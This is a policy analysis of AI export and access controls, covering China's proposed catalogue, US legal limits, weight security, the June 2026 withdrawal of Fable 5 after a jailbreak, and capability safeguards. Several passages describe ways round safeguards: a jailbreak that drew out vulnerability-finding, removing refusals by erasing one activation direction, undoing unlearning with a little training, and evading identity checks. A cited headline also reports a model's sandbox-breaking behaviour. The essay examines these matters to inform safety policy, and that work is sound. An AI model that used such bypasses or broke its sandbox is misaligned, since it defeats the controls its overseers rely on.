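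By contrast, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and its Ministry of Science and Technology proposed on 16 October 2026 to add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export control catalogue. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the catalogue bans the export of some technologies and restricts the export of a longer list.

Rong Zhihui (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the Chinese magazine *Southern Window*, went through the proposed criteria. The core technology of a large model would be restricted if the model meets any one of three tests:

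- training took at least 10^26 operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- its capabilities rank among the top ten in the world.

Models trained on data that the state classes as "important" would be restricted too, and those trained on "core" data could not be exported at all.

The first test uses the same number as 4E091, but the second catches models that the first may miss. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Many of the largest models use only a small part of their parameters for each token, and only that part counts. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

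6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations,

or about a thirtieth of the threshold. If a model of Kimi K3's size used 50 billion parameters per token, it would need some 330 trillion tokens to reach 10^26. It would pass the 2 trillion mark on the day its designers settled its size.

The ranking test is the closest of the three to what a government presumably cares about, but it is also the hardest to apply. Rankings differ between benchmarks, and a model can drop out of the top ten because competitors have released better ones. When a developer starts training a model, it can't know whether it will need a licence once training is finished.

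Rong applied the tests to four well-known Chinese models:

| Model | Parameters | Weights | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 2.8 trillion | Open version | Over the size limit, but the open version is excluded |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | Over 2 trillion | Open version | Over the size limit, but the open version is excluded |
| ERNIE 5.0 (Baidu) | Over 2 trillion | Closed | Restricted |
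| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | Published in full | Under the size limit and in the top ten, but excluded |

The exclusion applies to technology already in the public domain, for instance through open-source release or an academic paper. So although Kimi K3 is more than large enough to be restricted, the proposal doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded. An unpublished successor of the same size would be restricted until Moonshot released it.

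The American rule put publication outside BIS's control altogether, but China's proposal would treat a new open-source release as an export. China would then grant the licence automatically, in most cases as soon as the company files, a ministry spokesperson said on the day of the announcement. Developers would lose little time, but the ministry would know about each release and have a procedure it could later make stricter.

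The ministry seems to have considered controls much stricter than automatic licences. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* relays reports from the summer that the ministry had asked companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign downloads of their weights. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was releasing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model as the proposal came out, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

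For anything short of open release, the spokesperson said, the test is whether restricted technology leaves China. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad therefore counts as an export, though a company that uses its own overseas cloud can get an automatic licence. Foreign use of the model through an API, app or website does not count, because the users do not receive the technology. Lightweight versions that run on a user's own device are also exempt, according to Xinhua, the state news agency, even though their weights do leave the country.

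All this makes sense if the main worry is that foreign companies will acquire Chinese technology. Rong traces the proposal to Manus, an AI agent developed in China whose maker moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Chinese regulators forbade the deal in April 2026. The proposal is a much weaker defence against misuse, because a criminal abroad could still use a restricted model through its API or download an open one.

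The licensing rules were a draft, and the public had until 15 November to comment. But registration took effect at once and continues until the revised catalogue comes into force. Before exporting a listed technology, a company must tell the ministry the recipient, destination country, intended use and price. This requirement applies when the company sells the technology to a foreign party, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign ownership or control. It also covers deals already under way. Companies have to judge for themselves whether they are covered.

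The first registrations went through quickly. On 22 October, six days after the announcement, a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television said that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had completed the process for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

### Could the United States restrict publication?

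BIS could write a rule without an exemption for published weights, but the rule would face several legal obstacles. The easiest to remove is the general exclusion of published information from the export rules, because it is a regulation that BIS can amend. BIS has done so before, keeping publicly available encryption software under control for years after other published software was exempt. Some developers still have to notify the government when they post encryption software.

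Congress set a firmer limit in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most American sanctions, which does not let a president block trade in "information or informational materials". Congress added this exemption in 1988 and widened it in 1994 to cover any format, listing examples such as films, photographs, CD-ROMs and artworks. In 2020 federal judges relied on this exemption to block parts of the first Trump administration's ban on TikTok. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the legal basis for the chip rules, applies the same limit. Both laws make exceptions to this limit, including for some materials that the government controls to prevent the spread of weapons.

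It is unsettled whether model weights are informational materials. They are a digital file that people publish and study, which suggests they are. But most people download them to do a job, as they would use a machine tool, and learn nothing from reading them. The question also matters for imports, because a president who used emergency powers to stop Americans from downloading Kimi K3 would have to argue that its weights are not informational materials.

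Controls on publishing model weights also raise a First Amendment question. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which require a person to get permission before publishing. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged the rule that he needed a licence to post the source code of an encryption program. A federal appeals panel ruled for him in 1999, holding that source code was a form of expression and that the licensing scheme lacked the safeguards the Supreme Court had required of film censors in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Under *Freedman*, the censor must decide within a short fixed time, a judge must be able to review the decision promptly, and the government must go to court to justify the ban. The appeals court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000)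 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code.

Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code, because programmers write source code partly for each other to read, while nobody can read 2.8 trillion numbers and say what they mean. A closer precedent may be *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), in which an appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The judges accepted that the program was speech but allowed the restriction because it was aimed at what the program did. Under the standard they applied, a restriction must serve a substantial government interest unrelated to suppressing speech and may not burden much more speech than necessary.

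It would also have to show that the restriction does some good, which is difficult when people can download a similar model from a Chinese company. A law against publishing any model trained with more than 10^26 operations looks vulnerable on both counts. A narrower law would stand a better chance. It could, for instance, cover only models that gave serious help with biological weapons in tests, set a deadline for the decision, and let a judge review it. The case for restriction would be strongest for a model whose dangerous abilities no published model could match.

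### Encryption and intrusion software

Opponents of weight controls most often cite US encryption controls as a precedent. Until 1996 the United States classed strong encryption as a munition. Companies could easily export only weakened versions, typically with 40-bit keys, and in 1995 a French student broke one such key in eight days using idle computers. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP had spread abroad soon after its release in 1991. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years, then dropped the case. His supporters also printed the source code as a book, which they could lawfully export, and scanned it back in in Europe. The government lifted most of the controls in 2000.

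Some of this history applies directly to model weights. The American government could not recall PGP, foreign programmers could supply their own encryption, and the exemption for published material created a loophole that the government never closed. The products weakened for export also did lasting harm. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted export-grade keys, which let attackers force a secure connection to use weak encryption.

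But a competent programmer could write an encryption program from a published paper in a few days. Very few developers could reproduce a frontier model's weights, so a government can talk to all of them. Encryption was also mostly a defensive tool that banks and shops needed to do business online, so the controls directly weakened everyone's security. Weight controls would have drawbacks too, but customers who can't get the weights can often use a hosted model instead. The encryption story is good evidence that controls fail after publication, but much weaker evidence about whether they can work before it.

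The rule on intrusion software failed instead because its wording was too broad. In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of some forty countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed to cover tools for creating and running software that breaks into computers. Their target was companies that sold spyware to repressive governments. When BIS proposed putting this into American law in 2015, security researchers pointed out that the wording also covered much of their own work, such as testing a client's network or telling a foreign company about a flaw in its product. After receiving more than 260 comments, most of them critical, BIS withdrew the proposal and went back to negotiate. In 2017 the members exempted disclosing flaws and responding to attacks. The American rule took effect only in 2022.

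A control on weights mostly avoids this trouble with definitions, because a file and the computing power used to train it are easier to describe than the purpose of a tool. Slow revision remains a problem. The Wassenaar members took four years to repair a badly worded entry, and frontier models now go out of date in months.

### Keeping the file from thieves

Licensing rules don't help if somebody steals the weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, listed 38 ways to attack them, from bribing an employee to tampering with hardware before delivery. They also defined five security levels, each based on the kind of attacker it should be able to stop.

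| Level | Attacker | Rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One specialist, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operation by a leading cyber power | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operation by a leading cyber power | A thousand people, several years, $1 billion |

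The first steps the RAND team recommended are fairly ordinary. A developer should keep all copies of the weights on a small number of closely watched systems, reduce the number of people who can access them, and have outsiders try to break in. Higher security levels require hardware that keeps the weights encrypted even while the model is running. The team concluded that no company could reach SL5 at the time, and that doing so would take new research and help from national security agencies.

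The large size of model weights makes them harder to steal over a network. When American prosecutors charged the Google engineer Linwei Ding in 2024 with stealing trade secrets about its AI computers, they said he had been uploading documents to a personal account for about a year. If a developer limits how much data can leave its systems, several terabytes of weights can't be hidden in ordinary traffic the way documents can. At 10 megabits a second, 2.8 terabytes would take 26 days to transfer, which gives a security team time to notice. A thief can shorten this by compressing the weights, though that usually reduces the model's quality. A network limit also doesn't stop an employee from walking out with a drive.

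Companies only partly disclose how well they protect their model weights. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter security for its most capable models, including limits on outgoing data and a requirement that two people approve access to the weights. It said these measures should stop most criminal groups and corporate spies, but did not claim protection against the most sophisticated attackers, such as states that specifically target the company, or against insiders with special access. This is roughly SL3 on RAND's scale. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 recommended about SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons, and SL4 only for models that could fully automate AI research.

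These security levels are reasonable against criminals but would probably not keep out a determined intelligence service, which is the attacker that matters most if controls on weights are meant to hold back a rival state. A state that stole a model would have good reason to keep the theft secret and run the copy on its own machines, where the developer could not see it.

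## What does controlling access to hosted models achieve?

A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse users, monitor what they do and end their access at any time. It has no such control over someone who has a copy of the weights. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off two models worldwide within five hours of a government order, far faster than any control on chips or weights has worked. The order required it to exclude only foreigners, but Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign.

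### What a host can do

| Measure | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | The user shows an official document or company registration | False or borrowed papers |
| Refusal by place or owner | The host turns away connections from some countries and companies with owners there | Rerouted connections, shell companies |
| Rate limit | The host caps each account's requests or spending | Many accounts |
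| Logging | The host keeps requests and answers and searches them for abuse | Often finds abuse only after it has begun |
| Suspension | The host closes the account | The user opens another |
| New safeguards | The host changes its filters for everyone at once | More harmless requests blocked |
| Withdrawal | The host switches the model off | Everyone loses it |

Identity checks make most of the other measures work better. A host that knows only a user's email address can suspend the account, but the user can open another within minutes. OpenAI asks organisations for a government-issued identity document before giving them API access to some of its models, and each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days. The 90-day limit may matter as much as the document, because it restricts how many accounts one person can open.

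Rate limits depend on this too. The search that found the OpenBSD flaw cost just under $20,000. If a host capped new accounts at $500 a month, one account would need more than three years to pay for that search, while forty accounts could do it in a month.

Refusing customers because of who owns them resembles the headquarters test in the chip rules. Anthropic bars use of its products from within China, and since September 2025 it has also refused companies anywhere that are more than half owned by companies in countries it does not serve. Logging burdens honest customers, many of whom would rather have a provider delete confidential material at once. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that its 30-day retention rule carried "real costs" with customers but said it needed the data to investigate jailbreaks.

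### Access for selected users

Unusually, Anthropic gave access to its most capable cybersecurity models only to users it had chosen. Through Project Glasswing, announced in April 2026, it gave the first Mythos model to partners including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to about 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. OpenAI has a similar group called Daybreak, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC story.

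Vetting is easy when the host invites companies like Microsoft, because everyone knows who they are and what they would do with a tool for finding flaws. Open applications are harder to judge. Under OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026, individuals could apply by proving their identity and companies could request access for a whole team. The host can use proof of identity to establish whom to hold responsible, but not what the applicant intends. A two-person security firm in Warsaw, for example, may have little to show beyond a website and a few letters from clients.

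A short list of approved organisations also leaves out most defenders, including many that need help more than Amazon does. Even a short list can give many people access. If fifty organisations each admit 200 engineers, 10,000 people could misuse the model, and the host knows hardly any of them.

### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June and gave Mythos 5 to a few Glasswing partners. A source close to the company said it had told the government about the planned release several times and met no objection, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

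On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies some of its computing power, called administration officials. Its researchers had found a way to make Fable identify software flaws despite its safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. According to Digital Today, the administration had the National Security Agency (NSA) review Amazon's findings and decided that the evidence was sufficient.

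Officials then spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., cited a national security threat without giving details, and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The company now needed a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

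Government officials gave different reasons for acting. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick wrote of a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. According to Business Recorder, White House adviser David Sacks said officials had acted "reluctantly" after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) also reports a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used Amazon's technique, but its unnamed sources did not explain the basis for that suspicion. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

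Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and had turned up minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom Anthropic shared Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response was far out of proportion to what the researchers had found. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

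Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) named models that had reproduced the results, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, and anyone with access to those models could check. If the tests were sound, withdrawing Fable did not keep that particular help from anyone. The tests do not rule out the government's wider fear that somebody would find a better way past the safeguards.

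### Why nationality was the wrong test

A host has little information about its users' nationality. An IP address shows roughly where a connection comes from and a bank card shows where the bank is, but neither shows citizenship. Even a passport would not be enough, because US export rules do not count lawful permanent residents as foreign persons. An Indian engineer in Seattle with a green card could lawfully have used Fable but a colleague on a work visa could not, and Anthropic would have needed their immigration papers to tell them apart.

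Many users also never log in to Anthropic. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned companies that foreign employees might reach the models indirectly, through internal tools, automated agents or programming software that passes requests on. Anthropic can see which company's account a request came from, but only the company can know which employee is behind it, and sometimes the company doesn't know either.

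Commerce soon adopted a criterion that a host can apply. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with "their foreign national employees" and Anthropic's own, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). This allowed a French engineer at a listed American power company to use the model but still excluded an unlisted British hospital. Fable remained restricted until 30 June, when Commerce lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned worldwide the next day. Mythos returned first to a set of American organisations, while Anthropic and the government continued to discuss access for other American and foreign partners.

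Along the way, Anthropic promised government testers early access to any model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the model's safeguards. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, share its threat reports before publication, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It trained a new filter against Amazon's technique, but the filter also blocks a larger number of harmless coding requests. Anthropic described the commitments as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, so the order may have led to fewer new commitments than the list suggests.

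As a mechanism, the access control was quick to impose and undo. By contrast, BIS took some seventeen months after Nvidia's own sales ban to blacklist Megaspeed, and no government can withdraw model weights once they are published. But the order was wrong about whom to exclude, and because it took effect so quickly, the mistake affected every user that same evening.

### Is a model's answer an export?

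Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, with which BIS can tell a single company that it needs a licence, effective at once and without public comment. BIS had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, as Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains. Mayer Brown list the two legal grounds that Lutnick cited:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
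- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the first power before. Four members of Congress asked in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) whether Commerce had followed the consultation and public notice process the law requires for that power. The military intelligence provision fits the concern about China and Russia but not the scope of the order, which also applied to people in countries such as Norway. Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

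Both grounds also assume that something leaves the country or is transferred to foreigners. BIS had considered related questions in three advisory opinions and reached the opposite conclusion each time. The first, in 2009, concerned rented computing capacity. In 2011 BIS said that a cloud provider did not need a licence merely because foreign administrators ran its systems, and in 2014 it said that letting customers use software on a provider's server did not export the software to them. The opinions were still on the BIS website when Lutnick wrote his letter, and the cloud industry had relied on them for years.

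For foreigners inside the United States, the legal test is whether Anthropic "released" technology to them, which the rules treat as an export to their home country. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, argues that it did not. Users receive answers to their prompts but don't see the weights, architecture or source code, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology does not by itself count as a release. Commerce could answer that users can extract a model's abilities by distillation. But the same rules exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from this kind of export, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to source code. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should then make every conversation with a model a release.

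Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some of a model's answers might qualify. A working attack tool that a model writes for a customer in Moscow could plausibly be an export, whereas a summary of a lease could not. On this theory, Commerce could justify banning all foreign access only by showing that Anthropic's filters were too weak to block the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed. The Harvard Law Review essay objects that Lutnick's letter named the models and did not mention particular answers.

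The government's case was strongest for applying the order to the foreign researchers at Anthropic who work directly with the weights, because giving unpublished weights to a foreign employee looks much more like an ordinary release of technology. But enforcing the order against them would also have done the most harm, since, as Rozenshtein points out, they include people who would have to repair the safeguards. Commerce exempted them after two weeks.

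Congress could remove much of the doubt by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce control foreigners' use of restricted items over a network in the same way as it controls transfers. The House passed the bill in January 2026. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to Congress.wiki, and was still pending at the end of June. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take the bill as a sign that Commerce did not already have this power. Legislatures sometimes confirm a power that an agency already has, so this inference is uncertain, but the three advisory opinions support it. Even if the bill became law, Commerce would still have to show that a given model is a controlled item. The rule BIS issued in November 2026 also left the question open, because it licensed the chips in a data centre and not the service that the data centre sells.

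Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5 and claimed a contractual right to use it, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's legal authority. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) records that Legion dropped the case after access returned. The court therefore did not rule on the legal question, and Commerce can still try the same kind of letter again.

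### Who decides who gets a new model?

Ten days before the directive, President Trump had signed an executive order that left the decision with the companies. Under the order, the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency were to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Agencies had until 1 August to design a voluntary framework under which developers would show the government such models before release. The government could have a model for up to 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order disclaimed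 any power to require licences or advance clearance for AI models.

After 12 June the arrangement looked less voluntary. An administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, after telling the government who they were. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" that would lead to wider availability within weeks, but complained that the government's reviews were not sustainable.

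In July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration had begun to dictate which companies could use the newest models. One source said that Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, would put the White House in charge of approving companies' access. A White House official denied that the White House gives approvals and said that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

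These accounts can be reconciled. A developer that has just seen a competitor lose its two best models for almost three weeks has a strong reason to agree to a voluntary request, so officials need not order anything. However, the reports of direct control rest on anonymous sources. In November Anthropic was still taking applications for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes, so developers kept at least some part in the vetting.

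It is also unclear who speaks for the government. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department, the Treasury, the NSA, the national cyber director and the White House science office all took part in the technical talks with Anthropic in June. The four members of Congress asked who decides whether a model may return and by what criteria. Classified tests may give officials a consistent standard, but customers that depend on a model will not be able to read that standard.

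### False names, resellers and stolen accounts

Every control on access depends on the host knowing whom it is serving. The simplest way to get around this is with a false identity document. In 2024 journalists bought a computer-generated picture of an identity card for $15 and used it to pass a cryptocurrency exchange's identity check. Checking the document against official records or asking for a live video makes this harder, but it does not help when someone uses another person's real identity. In 2025 an American court sentenced an Arizona woman who had used stolen identities to help North Korean computer workers get jobs at more than 300 US companies. Those companies did not know who was working for them, and a host that approves an organisation relies on it to know that.

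Resellers profit from the same weakness. Some resale is legal, as when a cloud company sells a model to its own customers or a software firm builds one into a product, but it still puts another company between the host and the user. Illicit resellers open large numbers of accounts in permitted countries and pass on requests from places the host refuses to serve. The address and payment card look local to the host, and when it closes one account, the reseller moves the traffic to another. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that one such network had run more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixing attempts to copy Anthropic's models with ordinary customers' requests. Hosts look for accounts that share payment details or show coordinated activity. But the size of this trade is a poor measure of misuse, because many buyers presumably just want help with their code and live in countries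 the host doesn't serve.

A thief using a stolen account avoids the identity check, because the rightful owner has already passed it. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that had collected customers' exposed access keys, used them to reach image generators on Microsoft's cloud, and sold that access with tools for evading the safeguards. A key from a selected-user programme would be worth far more to a thief, because it gives access to a model with fewer safeguards. Hosts can make stolen keys less useful by accepting them only from the customer's own network, making them expire quickly and checking sudden changes in use.

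These methods cost an attacker money and leave records, so access controls still deter casual misuse and help investigators afterwards. They are much weaker against an intelligence service, which can create companies, recruit employees and steal credentials. A nationality check would therefore have hindered an honest Canadian student more than a Russian officer with an American front company, even though the Commerce letter named foreign military intelligence as the danger.

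The harm to legitimate users is harder to avoid. Withdrawing a model affects more people than refusing one applicant, because it affects everyone who has built on the model. Legion said that each day without Fable was eroding its ability to survive (Thubron, *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*). CEPA, a policy research institute, argued that the shutdown hurt defenders who were using the models against cyberattacks. Anthropic's older models stayed available, which reduced the harm, though Greenberg Traurig warned that switching models could require new checks on security, contracts and data handling.

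A prudent company will now keep a backup model from another supplier, perhaps one outside the United States. This protects the company from the next sudden order but gives the US government less control.

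## Can dangerous capabilities be restricted directly?

The June directive sorted users by nationality, which is a poor guide to what they will do with a model. A capability control is based on what the model can do, regardless of its size or who uses it. Developers can withhold particular abilities fairly well while a model stays on their own servers, but most of their methods fail once the weights are public. Even on a hosted model, these methods work better in biology than in cybersecurity, where defenders need nearly the same skills as attackers.

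### From a dangerous ability to a rule

A developer or regulator first has to define a dangerous capability precisely enough to test for it. Testers then measure that capability in the model, and the developer adds stronger safeguards if the result crosses a threshold.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 defines two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model at the CB-1 level could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, while one at CB-2 could stand in for the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons. In the tests described in Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, experts tried to get dangerous help from the model, automated tests measured its skills, and an exercise with biologists and AI experts checked whether it could match human specialists. The company concluded, with some uncertainty,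 that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It therefore kept its existing safeguards, which reserve research biology for approved users.

Such a definition is hard to turn into a measurement. An exam score shows what a model knows, but the danger depends on *uplift*, the difference the model makes to what a person could do anyway. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes a study that measured uplift by having people without expertise write laboratory protocols for viral recovery, some with leading AI models and some with only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times higher in the AI group, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. If one in five people in the internet group had succeeded, that ratio would mean slightly more than half succeeded in the AI group. This is good evidence of uplift at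 one step, but somebody still has to carry out the protocol in a laboratory.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives this procedure some legal force. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining which thresholds they use to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and what they do when a model reaches one. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers expert-level help with a biological weapon and cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

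The Act lets companies set their own thresholds. A reckless developer can set a high one and still comply, as long as it does what it published. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes somewhat further. Its signatories must define measurable tiers for a fixed list of risks, including weapons and cyberattacks, but they also choose where the tiers lie.

### Four ways to withhold an ability

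Developers usually begin with **trained refusals**, showing the model many harmful requests and rewarding it for declining. This works best when a request is openly malicious. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, gave the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 30 plainly malicious requests, and the model refused most of them, even when the testers used publicly known jailbreaks (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). But it never refused when given ten tasks that involved building attacks on a web browser's software without the malicious framing.

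Anyone who holds the weights can also remove the refusals. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) found a single pattern of internal activity that accompanied refusal in each of 13 open-weight models. Erasing this pattern largely stopped the model from refusing and left its other abilities intact. CAISI therefore treats its own results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

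**Classifiers** like those in Fable check both the user's requests and the model's answers, and interrupt when they detect something forbidden. Developers write rules about what to allow, generate examples from them and train the classifier on those examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., Anthropic, 2025) tested an early version against 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts. The success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%, while the system refused 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary traffic and needed about 24% more computing power. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 complied with none of an outside tester's single requests for help with planning attacks, writing exploits and evading defences, with or without any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. Classifiers are probably the strongest protection for a hosted model, but someone who runs the weights on their own machines can leave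 them out.

**Data filtering** removes dangerous material before training, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after automatically filtering out text related to biological threats. The models did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tests. They also resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training on the missing subject, over ten times as much as earlier protections had withstood. In computing terms that is still a modest obstacle:

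6 × 6.9 × 10^9 × 3 × 10^8 ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 operations,

or about nine hours on one H100 at 40% of its peak speed. An attacker would probably find it harder to collect the right text than to pay for the chip. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information that a user put into the prompt, so a person who already has the relevant papers loses less.

**Unlearning** tries to remove knowledge from a model after training. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It also described altering models so that their scores on the biology and cybersecurity questions fell nearly to chance, while most of their general knowledge remained. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki and colleagues, 2024) showed that training such a model on ten unrelated examples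 restored most of the lost abilities. Those examples couldn't have taught the model the hazardous knowledge, so it must still have been in the weights.

| Method | On a hosted model | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Stop plain requests, weak against disguised ones | Easily removed |
| Classifiers | Strongest protection, with some false alarms | Absent unless the user chooses to run them |
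| Data filtering | Lasting, but users can supply the missing facts | Lasts longest, until someone retrains the model |
| Unlearning | Suppresses direct answers | Often undone with a little training |

Filtering is therefore the best of the four for a developer who intends to publish a model. It suits subjects that come from a recognisable body of text, such as work on particular pathogens, but not finding software flaws, an ability that emerged from general skill at coding. It may also fail to remove some biological abilities. Anthropic found that its Mythos-class models, which it had not explicitly trained for the task, outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. The virus was a harmless one used in gene therapy, but filtering out papers on dangerous viruses may not remove an ability that comes from general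 reasoning about biology.

### One model, two products

Anthropic relies mainly on classifiers to sell one model as two products. Fable users get a notice when a weaker model answers instead. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Opus 4.8 now answers the blocked cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 answers the blocked biology requests.

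For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four classes:

| Class | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, breaking into a client's network to test it | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
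| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow |

Anthropic says it will block the high-risk class until it has better ways to limit access to only those people with good reasons. The blocks in the low-risk class are a deliberate "safety margin", because a classifier that triggers on many probably harmless requests is less likely to miss a harmful one. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

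Anthropic has since narrowed the blocks. From September 2026, Fable 5.1 could look for flaws in source code but still could not write exploits for them. Anthropic says this and other changes cut interventions by the cybersecurity classifiers by about 60% per session for users of its coding tool. Pogorelec reports that cybersecurity blocks fell by about another 60% in early tests of Fable 5.2. If the two measurements are comparable, about a sixth of the original interruptions remain (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16). Anthropic maintains that the safeguards in 5.2 are as robust as those in 5.1.

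Approved users get the same model with fewer restrictions. In October, Anthropic set up three tiers of access (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026), and a security team can apply for the tier its work requires. A separate programme for the life sciences lifts the restrictions on professional biology but keeps the other safeguards, so a vaccine researcher still can't use the model to write exploits.

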